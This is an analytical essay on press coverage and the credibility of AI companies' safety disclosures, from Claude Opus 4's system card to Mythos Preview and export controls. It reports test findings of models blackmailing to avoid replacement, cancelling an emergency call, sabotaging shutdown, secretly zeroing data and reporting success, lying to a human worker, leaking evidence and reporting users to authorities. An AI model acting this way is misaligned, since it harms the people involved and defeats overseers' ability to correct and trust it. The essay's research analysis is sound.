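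The articles were usually more careful than their headlines. The table also covers Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail*, HuffPost's *Amazon-Backed AI Model Would Try To Blackmail Engineers* (2025), Nolan's Fortune article *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (2025), and a Quartz story that opened with the murderous computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Apollo refers to Apollo Research, an outside group that Anthropic hired to test an early version of the model.

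| Article | Says the model had only two options | How often it chose blackmail | Another finding from the card | Outside expert | Reporting of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | No | "Multiple occasions" | Deception by an early version | Apollo, from the card | Questions to Anthropic's executives |
| BBC | Yes | "Often" | Whistleblowing | None | None |
| Nolan, Fortune | Yes | "Most" scenarios | Help with planning terrorist attacks | Apollo, from the card | Answers from Anthropic about its safety level |
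| Fox Business | Yes | 84%, with the condition | Copying itself to outside servers | Apollo, from the card | None |
| PC Gamer | No | 84%, with part of the condition | Copying itself, "spiritual bliss" | Apollo, from the card | None |
| Shibu, Entrepreneur | Yes | 84%, without the condition | Whistleblowing | None | None |
| Quartz | Yes | "Often" | Obeying harmful instructions | Apollo, from the card | None |
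| HuffPost | Yes | "Often" | Planning terrorist attacks | None | None |
| Semafor | No | Not given | None | None | None |

These nine articles illustrate the coverage but aren't a representative sample, so the totals can't describe the coverage as a whole. A proper estimate would need a much larger collection, with several people classifying each article. The collection that Allaham and colleagues studied ends in October 2024, seven months before this card was published.

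Even so, the nine articles have a lot in common. All but PC Gamer made clear that the company or the emails were fictional, and six of the nine explained that the model had only two options. Eight gave at least one other finding. But none of the reporters interviewed an outside expert about the test. Five used findings from Apollo, which is outside Anthropic, but took them from Anthropic's document. The BBC and Shibu both quoted a post on X by Aengus Lynch, who worked on AI safety at Anthropic.

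Leaving out a condition could make the model look better or worse. The 84% came from the version of the test in which the model had less reason to resist. Shibu omitted that condition, so readers didn't learn that other versions had produced even more blackmail. Omitting the two-option limit made the model look worse, because readers could assume that it had chosen blackmail over something milder.

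Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3, because it couldn't rule out that the model could help someone build biological or other weapons of mass destruction. The safeguards made the model harder to steal and blocked some questions about weapons, but Anthropic hadn't designed them to prevent blackmail. Axios and HuffPost reported the reason correctly, but Fox Business wrongly reported that the model's "concerning behavior" had led to the stricter safeguards. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* also linked them to the blackmail and escape attempts.

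PC Gamer reported that the model had pretended to be less capable than it was during testing, and quoted the system card as evidence. The quotation didn't support the claim, because it came from Anthropic's definition of this behavior rather than a test result. Anthropic wrote that it had found little evidence of the behavior in any version it tested. The story still had some basis, since Apollo had found that an early version was capable of it.

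Some later coverage also said less about the scenario. A month after the release, Urbain (2025) wrote about the wider problem for the news agency AFP in *AI is learning to lie, scheme, and threaten its creators*. The headline on Fortune's website mentioned "stress-testing scenarios", but the photo caption said that Claude "lashed back by blackmailing an engineer" without mentioning that the engineer was fictional.

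### Findings that got less attention

Anthropic, however, wrote that the most concerning problem in its tests was that early versions of the model would follow harmful instructions from whoever set them up. One version, told to act as a shopping assistant for illegal markets, searched for weapons-grade nuclear material. Others gave advice on attacking infrastructure. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out a set of training examples dealing with such instructions. It restored them, made other changes, and reported that the final model rarely behaved this way.

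Nolan, Quartz and HuffPost all reported this problem, but only HuffPost quoted Anthropic's statement that many of its most concerning findings were of this kind. Blackmail probably got more coverage because it makes a more dramatic story than an AI following instructions, which seems normal for a computer. Anthropic had also largely fixed the obedience problem before release.

Apollo advised Anthropic not to release the early version, even to its own staff, because it schemed and deceived so often. This was arguably the most awkward finding for the company. Axios and Nolan reported the advice, while Fox Business, PC Gamer and Quartz reported Apollo's findings without it. Anthropic blamed most of the behavior on the problem with harmful instructions. It admitted that it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model, but concluded from similar tests of its own that the behavior was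 now roughly in line with that of other models. In the nine articles, no reporter asked why nobody had repeated Apollo's tests.

None of them mentions prompt injection either, although it was a more immediate risk for anyone letting the model operate a computer. Anthropic tried to hijack the model with hidden text or pop-ups in about 600 scenarios. The model resisted 89% of attacks with safeguards on and 71% without them, compared with 74% for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, without safeguards.

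Some relevant facts were not in the card. Mowshowitz noted in *Claude 4 You* that Anthropic had weakened the security requirements for AI Safety Level 3 nine days before first using it. The change reduced the protection required against some of the company's own employees. Anthropic's public list of policy changes included the change, but the launch-day articles that described the new level as stricter didn't mention it.

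### The backlash

Much of the anger after the release was about a different finding. In another set of simulations, Anthropic gave the model evidence of serious wrongdoing, access to tools and an instruction such as "take initiative". The model sometimes locked users out of systems or emailed the authorities. In the card's example, it discovered fraud in a simulated company's drug trial and wrote to US health officials, copying in the investigative newsroom ProPublica.

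The story spread mainly through a post by Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, rather than through the card. VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior* quotes his first version, which said that if the model thought a user was doing something "egregiously immoral", it would contact the press and regulators. That version didn't mention the special instructions. Software developers were furious. One called the behavior illegal and said he would never give the model access to his computer.

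Bowman deleted the post, saying that people had taken it out of context. He said the behavior was not a new feature and was "not possible in normal usage". His correction added conditions that his first post lacked, but it may have been slightly too strong, since Anthropic had written in the card that it also saw similar, if less extreme, actions with subtler instructions.

VentureBeat also had to correct its article, which had first called the behavior a "feature", as though Anthropic had designed it. When its reporter asked about the backlash and the conditions for the behavior, a spokesperson pointed him to the system card. The card did contain the conditions, but the company gave no answer beyond the document he was asking about.

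Outsiders supplied some of the missing context. Mowshowitz reported that the developer Theo Browne quickly got models from OpenAI and xAI to behave the same way, and that the journalist Kelsey Piper did so with OpenAI's o3. Browne went on to build SnitchBench, a test of how readily different models report their users. Although the backlash began with an incomplete description of the finding, it led to tests that Anthropic didn't run or control.

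*When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) mentions another independent result from the same week. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities, announced that o3 had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown.

### A comparison, then a cause

Over the following year, Anthropic supplied much of the context for its own blackmail result. This began the day after the release, when the BBC and Shibu quoted Lynch's claim that blackmail occurred "across all frontier models". Readers could not yet check the claim because he had not published the evidence.

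The evidence came in June 2025, in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several developers. "This behavior isn't specific to Claude," Anthropic wrote. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, gave these results for the main scenario:

| Model | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 96% |
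| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta (xAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 79% |

Anthropic had changed the scenario so that the replacement had different goals from the model's own, so the rise from 84% to 96% doesn't mean that Claude had become more dangerous in a month. *Agentic Misalignment*, Willison's blog post about the study, also describes a scenario in which the executive planning the replacement is trapped in an overheating server room. A model could save itself by canceling the call to the emergency services. Claude Opus 4 did so in 65% of runs, GPT-4.5 in 7%, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none.

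Anthropic cautioned that it had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and that placing the important facts so close together might have prompted the models to use them. It also said it knew of no such incident in real use. But Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive far more often when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, so tests may understate the behavior when a model suspects it is being tested. Nolan reported the main caveats but quoted no outside expert.

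The comparison helped Anthropic, since "all leading models do this" is a less damaging story than "Claude does this". But outsiders were better able to check it than the original result, because Anthropic published the code and anyone with access to the other companies' models could run it.

In May 2026, Anthropic offered a cause for Claude's blackmail attempts. Palat's Gulf News story, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, quotes the company as saying that the behavior originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. Later training hadn't made it worse, but hadn't corrected it either. Anthropic said that showing the model examples of good behavior had limited success, and that teaching it why bad behavior was wrong worked better. Claude Haiku 4.5 never attempted blackmail in these tests.

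Palat didn't quote anyone outside Anthropic, and outsiders would find the explanation hard to test because they don't have the training data and can't train a second Claude without the stories about evil AI to see whether it behaves better. The success of the new training doesn't show that the stories caused the behavior, since the training could work whatever the cause. The design of the test must also explain part of the result, because the model preferred ethical methods when they were available.

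The explanation is still plausible, and the 2025 card describes a related case. Anthropic had accidentally trained the model on about 150,000 transcripts from its own research into deceptive AI. An early version sometimes played the deceptive AI and referred to a fictional chicken company from the experiment. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the transcripts had influenced the model's behavior more broadly. None of the nine articles mentioned the transcripts, so most readers had no earlier case for comparison when Anthropic blamed fiction a year later.

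If Anthropic is right, news coverage of the blackmail test could contribute to the problem, because it also describes an AI trying to save itself. Anthropic now marks its published transcripts so that developers can keep them out of training data, but news articles don't normally have such markers.

### GPT-4 and the hired worker

Reporters had turned a test in a system card into a famous story once before. In its March 2023 card for GPT-4, OpenAI described an experiment by the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR. The model messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

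Many news stories gave the impression that GPT-4 had come up with the whole plan and carried it out alone. GPT-4 did write the lie, but a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (not the Margaret Mitchell who helped invent model cards) pointed out the researcher's role later that year, after examining the testers' fuller account.

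Reporters covering the blackmail test in 2025 could find the two-option limit in the same passage as the 84% figure. OpenAI's short account of the GPT-4 test, however, left out most of the researcher's help, so a reporter could repeat it accurately and still mislead readers. The testers were investigating the danger that GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. OpenAI did report that they had found it ineffective at doing so, but that result attracted much less attention than GPT-4's lie.

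### A detail found in the transcripts

In July 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues published new simulations in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a post on Anthropic's research blog. They had searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, and they warned readers not to rank models by the results. They also published all the transcripts.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism based *'This is AI out of control'* (2026) on one of these. Claude Opus 4.5, playing an assistant called Atlas, found conflicting safety results for a new model at a simulated version of Anthropic. It reported them to the chief executive, who decided to go ahead anyway. Atlas told him it respected his decision, then helped a junior employee leak the evidence. The Bureau read the transcripts and discovered that the simulated executive was called Dario Amodei, the name of Anthropic's real chief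 executive. The researchers' 14,000-word post hadn't mentioned this.

The name doesn't change what the simulation shows about Claude, and it probably helped the Bureau get its headline. But unlike the nine articles about Opus 4, the Bureau's story included an interview with the lead researcher, Lynch, and a quote from an outside skeptic, Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company. Shenk said researchers can set up such scenarios to get a particular outcome, and that Anthropic seemed to have an incentive to present AI as very dangerous.

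The Bureau still took its subject from Anthropic's research, and it picked the case involving Anthropic's own model and chief executive. The same post described a case that may be more worrying, in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment at a simulated AI company, so it secretly replaced the key data with zeros and reported that the run had succeeded. Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them secretly. Of the other eleven models, one interfered secretly once and the rest never did. In another simulation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped a company founder hide a suspicious $35,000 payment from investors. Anthropic published the transcripts, so reporters could pursue any of these cases well beyond its summary.

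### Six incidents from OpenAI

OpenAI has also begun to report troubling behavior more regularly. In September 2026, it disclosed six incidents under a new framework for reporting misalignment. The New York Times covered the disclosure, and The Irish Times carried the story the next day as *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026). The rest of the headline said that OpenAI's systems had hidden errors.

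OpenAI supplied the incidents, the number and the word "misalignment", and the newspaper led with the most dramatic words available. A regular framework could make such stories more useful over time, because reporters could ask whether the next set of incidents is larger and whether a problem has returned. But they can't tell from a list of six incidents how many others OpenAI considered and left out.

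### Whose story was it?

There is a good case that the press followed Anthropic's lead on Opus 4. Every fact about the model's behavior in the nine articles came from Anthropic, its staff or a group it had hired. None of the articles addressed which books the company had used to train the model, although authors had been suing over this since 2024. Anthropic could also use the bad news to argue for its own work. When Axios questioned Jan Leike, who leads much of the company's safety research, he replied that such behavior showed "this work is very needed".

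Reporters didn't tell the story Anthropic had promoted. Its launch announcement focused on new standards for coding and AI agents, but the BBC opened with the blackmail and gave those claims one sentence. Most of the nine articles also left out the company's view of which safety finding mattered most. Goldman wrote that the results had made some users distrust both the model and Anthropic. Several of the developers VentureBeat quoted were the kind of customers the company wanted.

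These readings fit together if one separates the choice of tests from the choice of headline. Anthropic decided which results could become news, and reporters decided which of them did. Whether the card also narrowed their attention depends on what they would have written without it. Most of the nine articles appeared within a day or so of a product launch, so the likeliest alternative was a story about a faster coding assistant, not an investigation of pirated books. If so, the card led these reporters to ask more about safety, even though they didn't get far beyond its pages. (Some people suspect that frightening results also help to sell a model, which would weaken the claim that such coverage hurts the company.)

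Goldman also worried that the reaction would lead other companies to disclose less, as Verrecchia's theory would predict. The largest developers haven't clearly done so. By late 2026, Anthropic was publishing full transcripts of its models misbehaving and OpenAI had its framework for incidents, though new laws were also pushing them toward disclosure.

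## Warnings that also advertise

When an AI company warns that its model has a dangerous ability, the warning can also attract customers and investors. If the company announces that its model can find security flaws most experts would miss, a regulator has a reason to restrict the model, but a bank that wants to fix its own software has a reason to buy it, and investors have a reason to think the company is ahead of its rivals. Most theories of disclosure assume bad news that every reader holds against the company, such as a car maker's report that its brakes fail, which reduces sales, lowers the share price and draws regulators' attention. To judge how far to believe an AI company's warning, a reader has to work out what the company gains from it as well as what it loses.

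### One statement, two audiences

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, studied a speaker who knows something that two listeners don't. The speaker can talk to each listener in private or to both in public, and neither listener can check the claim. Adding a second listener can make the speaker more or less believable.

Suppose a company knows whether its model is dangerous or ordinary, and can describe it either way. The table shows what the company gains or loses by calling the model dangerous instead of ordinary, in two invented cases.

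| Who is listening | If the model is dangerous | If the model is ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | +5 | +1 |
| A strict regulator | −3 | −3 |
| **Customers and the regulator together** | **+2** | **−2** |
| Helpful officials | +1 | −1 |
| Investors | +3 | +3 |
| **Officials and investors together** | **+4** | **+2** |

Outsiders can believe a company that calls its model dangerous only if making that claim would help a company with a dangerous model and hurt one with an ordinary model.

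Customers pay more for a model they think is dangerous, though they soon leave if it turns out to be ordinary. A strict regulator restricts any model it thinks is dangerous. If the company spoke to each privately, it would always tell customers that the model is dangerous and the regulator that it is ordinary, so neither would learn anything. When it speaks publicly, it has to tell both the same thing. Calling the model dangerous is then profitable only if it really is dangerous, so both can believe the claim.

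Officials protect a dangerous model from thieves, which is worth 1 to the company. If the model is ordinary, their checks only waste the company's time. When the company talks to officials in private, they can believe it, because exaggerating would only bring it needless checks. Investors can't try the model, and they will pay 3 more for a company that says it has a dangerous one. When investors are listening too, a company with an ordinary model gains 2 by exaggerating, even after the time lost to checks, so officials can no longer believe the warning.

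Farrell and Gibbons call the effect that customers and the regulator have on each other "mutual discipline", and the effect that investors have on the officials "subversion". Their example of discipline is a firm that wants bond raters to think it is rich and its union to think it is poor. They proved that a speaker who would be honest with each listener in private can be honest with both in public. So a second audience makes the company less honest with the first only if the company has a reason to mislead the second.

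Sometimes the speaker would prefer to reveal nothing. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who knows which of two employees will get a promotion. If both will stay as long as they think they might get it, the boss is better off keeping quiet. An AI company may be in the same position if customers will buy its model unless they hear it is weak, and regulators will ignore the model unless they hear it is dangerous.

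Accounting researchers applied the idea to companies whose competitors read what they tell investors. In Newman and Sansing's *Disclosure Policies with Multiple Users* (1993), a company wants to inform its shareholders without encouraging a rival to enter its market, so it can make only vague statements believable. Frank Gigler's *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures* (1994) shows how the threat of competition can instead make disclosures more credible. Investors can believe a company that reports strong demand because the report also invites competition, which is costly. The cost of informing competitors made companies stay silent in Verrecchia's model, which assumed they couldn't lie. Gigler's model allows lying, and the cost deters companies from overstating demand.

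People also seem to respond to a second audience in practice. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, a laboratory experiment, Battaglini and Makarov found clear evidence that adding another audience changed communication between a sender and the original receiver.

### GPT-2 and the staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 and declined to publish the full version, citing concerns about malicious uses such as fake news, impersonation and spam. It released a much smaller version and described the decision as an experiment. The Guardian wrote in its headline that the model might be "too dangerous to release", and people kept using the phrase, although OpenAI hadn't called the model that in its post.

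OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, withholding the full model had little effect, because two recent Brown University graduates had published their own copy of it in August, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

Critics took the lack of misuse as proof that the warning had been publicity. But OpenAI didn't know in February what people would do with the model, and a precaution can be sensible even if nothing goes wrong. The financial evidence is also ambiguous. OpenAI had no commercial product at the time, so it gave up almost no revenue by withholding GPT-2. But it did need investors. It created a profit-making arm in March and received a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in July. Of the audiences in the example, OpenAI had investors but no strict regulator.

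### The announcement of Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and published a 244-page system card, but did not release the model to the general public. It gave access only to selected partners that maintain important software, for security work. Anthropic explained that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Defenders could use this ability to fix software, but attackers could use it too.

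In a footnote, Anthropic added that its Responsible Scaling Policy hadn't required it to hold the model back. It also concluded that catastrophic risks "remain low". The two positions are compatible because the policy's formal assessment covered biological and chemical weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not hacking. The company had therefore set itself no threshold for the danger in the headlines.

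Most of the card is also about other subjects. Its section on hacking takes up seven pages, compared with 39 on the model's possible welfare. Anthropic put more of the technical detail in a separate blog post and said in its announcement that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws.

Much of the public heard about the model from columnists. Thomas Friedman of the New York Times interrupted his coverage of the war with Iran to call Anthropic's decision a "terrifying warning sign". Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, objected that the announcement left out evidence, and the Guardian looked at the press operation behind it. A count of flaws is hard to interpret without knowing how many false alarms the model raised and how much work people did to sort them out.

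In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that one widely discussed test was easier than a real attack because Anthropic had turned off a standard protection. He also thought the model was only incrementally better than its predecessors. "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played," he wrote, though he agreed that the demonstration showed a need for better regulation and security.

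The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, made a similar case. Anthropic had said that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, found more than 500 previously unknown flaws, so the ability wasn't new. On one security benchmark, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. Newport considered this steady progress, though it also means the new model failed about half as often. He concluded that readers should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone independent has checked them.

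Anthropic's defense is that selling a model like this to everyone at once would let attackers use it on software that nobody has repaired yet. Giving defenders access a few months earlier lets them fix many of the flaws before attackers have anything similar. It would also be hard to do this quietly, because the partners' repairs would become public and other software makers needed to know that a wave of new flaws was coming.

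### What testers and software makers found

Within weeks, Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the claims. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks, a kind no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a person about 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts.

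Even here, the improvement can look large or small depending on the measure. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and Opus 4.6 completed 16. That is a moderate gain in steps, but completing half of them, as Opus 4.6 did on average, doesn't give an attacker control of the network. The institute also warned that its simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected target.

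Mozilla reported that a new version of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview. An earlier version had fixed 22 found with Opus 4.6. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), who quotes the report in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, calls 271 "an extraordinary number". Mozilla was working with Anthropic, and the two searches may have differed in effort as well as in the model, but the flaws were real and Mozilla had to fix them.

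Mozilla said it had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. The model was valuable because it found so many flaws so quickly.

The best-known evidence against Anthropic's claims was weaker than it first looked. Newport cited an experiment by the security researcher Stanislav Fort, in which all eight of the cheaper models tested found a flaw that Anthropic had highlighted. A reader commented below Newport's article that the experimenters had given those models the faulty piece of code, often with hints, so the models did not have to search for it. The experimenters wrote in their own report that the results were an upper limit on what the models could do in a search without help. The reader added that another result Newport cited, from the chief executive of Hugging Face, was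 the same experiment.

The critics had a better argument in how quickly rivals came close to Mythos Preview, although its hacking ability was real and it was still ahead. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded the AI Security Institute's forecast. In February the institute had estimated that models' hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. Shah's (2026) *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that in May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the network attack in six of ten attempts and outperformed GPT-5.5.

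### Signs of caution and signs of promotion

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 only to selected users. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, called this sequence "scare, hype, release". He pointed out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who later helped found Anthropic, had helped write OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, and accused them of using the same tactic for seven years. The overlap is a fair reason for suspicion, but the repetition doesn't show whether caution or publicity motivated them, because people who sincerely thought in 2019 that developers should sometimes hold models back would probably still think so in 2026.

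The money a company gives up is better evidence, if outsiders can estimate it. Anthropic held its best model back from general sale for about two months. But a large model is expensive to run, and a company that lacks the computers to serve everyone loses less by restricting it. The warning may also make investors value the company more highly, which could offset the lost sales. Suppose the delay cost $1 billion in sales. If the warning raised a $900 billion valuation by even 1%, shareholders would be $9 billion better off on paper. Marcus noted that Anthropic's valuation rose after the announcement, but its sales were also growing fast, so he couldn't show that the warning was the cause.

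Readers can also ask how much of the warning they can check. A company that only wants attention has no need to give details that might prove it wrong. Mozilla's security advisory (2026) for the new Firefox lists each flaw's number, its severity and who reported it. It credits one serious flaw to seven people "using Claude from Anthropic". Outsiders can look for the same details about the thousands of other flaws Anthropic mentioned. Some delay is reasonable, since publishing a flaw before it is fixed would help attackers. In the meantime, a company can publish a digital fingerprint of each report, which doesn't reveal the contents but lets anyone confirm later that the report existed at the time.

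Whether a restriction ends for the reason the company gave matters more than how long it lasts, since a short one may be right if defenders need only a few weeks. GPT-2's restriction ended after nine months, when others could already make a copy. Anthropic's ended only in part, because the public got Fable 5, with its safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 stayed with selected users. Marcus mentioned the safeguards but clearly wasn't impressed by them. Whether the release contradicted the April warning depends on how well the safeguards worked. Anthropic's policy hadn't required the restriction, so it gave outsiders no test for when the restriction should end.

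### The export-control directive

Anthropic got a much stronger reason to regret its warnings three days after the June release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone.

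An official told Axios that the government acted after another company claimed to have bypassed the model's safeguards and Anthropic refused to pause the release (*Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Semafor's sources identified the company as Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them too. A person close to Anthropic also told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix a problem (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

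Published accounts of the letter don't show Lutnick citing Anthropic's own risk statements. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), based on a copy of the letter, gives his reason as a fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) found that he cited laws but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

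The administration used Anthropic's statements to defend the order in public. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the company had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, and that a way past a cyberweapon's safeguards must be serious, as Tom's Hardware reported in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He also contrasted Anthropic's decision to keep selling the model with its past insistence that safety came first. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), thought that the models' reported abilities gave the government's finding "a factual basis in public record", and Anthropic had written a good part of that record. The firm still considered a worldwide restriction on those grounds unprecedented.

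It is harder to say whether the warnings caused the order. The government was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, and Semafor reported that officials also suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. The digital rights group EFF blamed the company for adding to public anxiety, but blamed the government more because it hadn't put export controls on other models with similar abilities. But OpenAI did limit its new GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on June 26, as Semafor reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

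On the same day, Lutnick let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 the department ended the directive, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models* (2026). Anthropic had gone without its best products for more than two weeks at an awkward time, as it had just filed confidentially to sell shares. Fortune (2026) put its latest valuation at more than $900 billion.

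These consequences don't show why Anthropic issued its warning in April. They would be evidence of sincerity only if Anthropic had expected them when it spoke, and the department had never used this power before. But they should change how readers treat the next warning. Before June, a company that called its model dangerous had investors listening and little to fear from American regulators. Now it risks losing the model for weeks, and Kessler told Congress that companies know his agency has "tools at our disposal". Farrell and Gibbons' reasoning implies that a company that still issues a public warning deserves more belief, while Verrecchia's implies that fewer companies will issue one.

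The directive also led Anthropic to change its emphasis. In April it had stressed how far Mythos Preview exceeded earlier models, whereas in June it stressed that Fable 5's risks were comparable to those of models already on the market. Both statements may be true, because the first was about a model's full abilities and the second was about what people could get from a model with safeguards in place. But the company emphasized the danger when explaining a restriction it had chosen, and the similarity to other models when opposing one the government had imposed.

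### What a true warning leaves in the background

Friedman, Marcus and Newport disagreed about how good Mythos Preview was at hacking, but readers of its card could have asked about several other things. Anthropic admitted that late in testing it had discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities. It also said that its judgments increasingly depended on opinion instead of clear test results, and that it was less confident than for any earlier model that AI wasn't dramatically speeding up its research.

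The announcement also made the danger seem to begin with public release, but some risks began when Anthropic gave its own staff an early version on February 24, six weeks before the announcement. It had been worried enough about damage to its internal systems to carry out a 24-hour review first, which it had never done before. If the model had sabotaged the company's work or copied sensitive files, keeping it from the public wouldn't have helped. Anthropic disclosed the date and the review, so a reporter could have asked what a 24-hour review can establish about a model that staff would then use for weeks.

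A warning about what a model could do in the wrong hands also does not show how well the company controls access to it. According to Tom's Hardware, unauthorized outsiders reached the restricted model in April by using information from a data breach.

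## What specialist readers find, and what only other sources reveal

A few people read every major system card closely, and their findings may reach reporters and officials who would never read one. But close readers can only work with what a company has written down, and research on corporate fraud suggests that much of what companies hide is discovered in other ways.

### How to take a card apart

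A close reader starts by comparing a new card with the company's last one and with its rivals' cards. This shows which tests and comparisons the company has dropped and which thresholds it has moved. Simula's reviewers read Anthropic's June card this way.

Next, the reader checks whether the company's arguments rule out other explanations for its results. A model may do well on a safety test because it is safe, because it recognized the test, or because its training rewarded it for looking good on similar tests. If someone else designed the test, the reader can ask the designers what the score means and whether the company ran the test properly. The reader can also rerun any test that works on the public version of the model, then publish a list of the questions the company hasn't answered and the results nobody outside can repeat.

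Mowshowitz does much of this for each important release. In *Claude Mythos*, his reading of the April card for Mythos Preview, he noticed that the model did worse than two older, weaker models on one biology test. A capable model that falls behind its predecessors may be failing on purpose. He expected Anthropic to mention investigating this possibility after reporting the result, but it didn't.

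Mowshowitz also did some arithmetic on a trial in which people planned laboratory work on a virus. Plans from the control group contained about ten critical failures on average, compared with five for people using an Opus model and four for people using Mythos Preview. One critical failure is enough to ruin a plan. If failures occur independently and the average is m, the chance of a plan with none is e^(−m), which is about 0.7% when the average is five and 1.8% when it is four. The drop from five to four would therefore nearly triple that chance. Mowshowitz, who put the figure for Mythos Preview at about 2%, pointed out that the true chance could be zero if some failures turn up in every plan.

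Reviewing a document in public can also prompt the company's staff to explain how it was worded, which outsiders rarely learn much about. Mowshowitz reprinted an exchange between Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, and Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who had worked on the card. Soares objected to Anthropic calling the model its best-aligned yet, because he thought the company had only trained away the visible warning signs. Thomas disagreed with part of this, but wrote that his own drafts had been blunter and that he would have pushed for different wording with more time. He also asked which other passages seemed misleading.

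Mowshowitz couldn't use the model, and he admitted he was taking Anthropic's word on why it held the model back. He thought a false claim would soon backfire because the company's partners would notice. By the August Risk Report he was warier, and wrote that he takes such documents seriously but "no longer" literally. He expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it.

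Close reading can also add to the bad publicity that discourages companies from publishing. Reviewers can reduce this problem by asking the company's rivals whether they have the same flaw, and by reporting which ones won't answer.

### Figures that outsiders had lacked

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse. Investigators and websites can recognize known abuse images by their digital fingerprints, but they need a classifier to find new ones. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that investigators and websites had relied on fewer than a handful of such tools, whose makers published very little about how well the tools worked.

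Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* explains that some developers train their detection tools on real abuse images, while others combine a nudity detector with a model that estimates age. The difference matters to users because the second kind of tool can miss an image in which the child's face isn't visible.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), which credits OpenAI as its source, repeated the company's main figures. The new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the old one while finding about as many abusive ones, and a flagged image would be about twice as likely to show abuse. The last figure follows from the first two, so it is not a separate achievement. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images, 100 of them abusive, and the new one flags 520 and still finds 100, the share of flagged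 images that show abuse rises from 10% to 19%.

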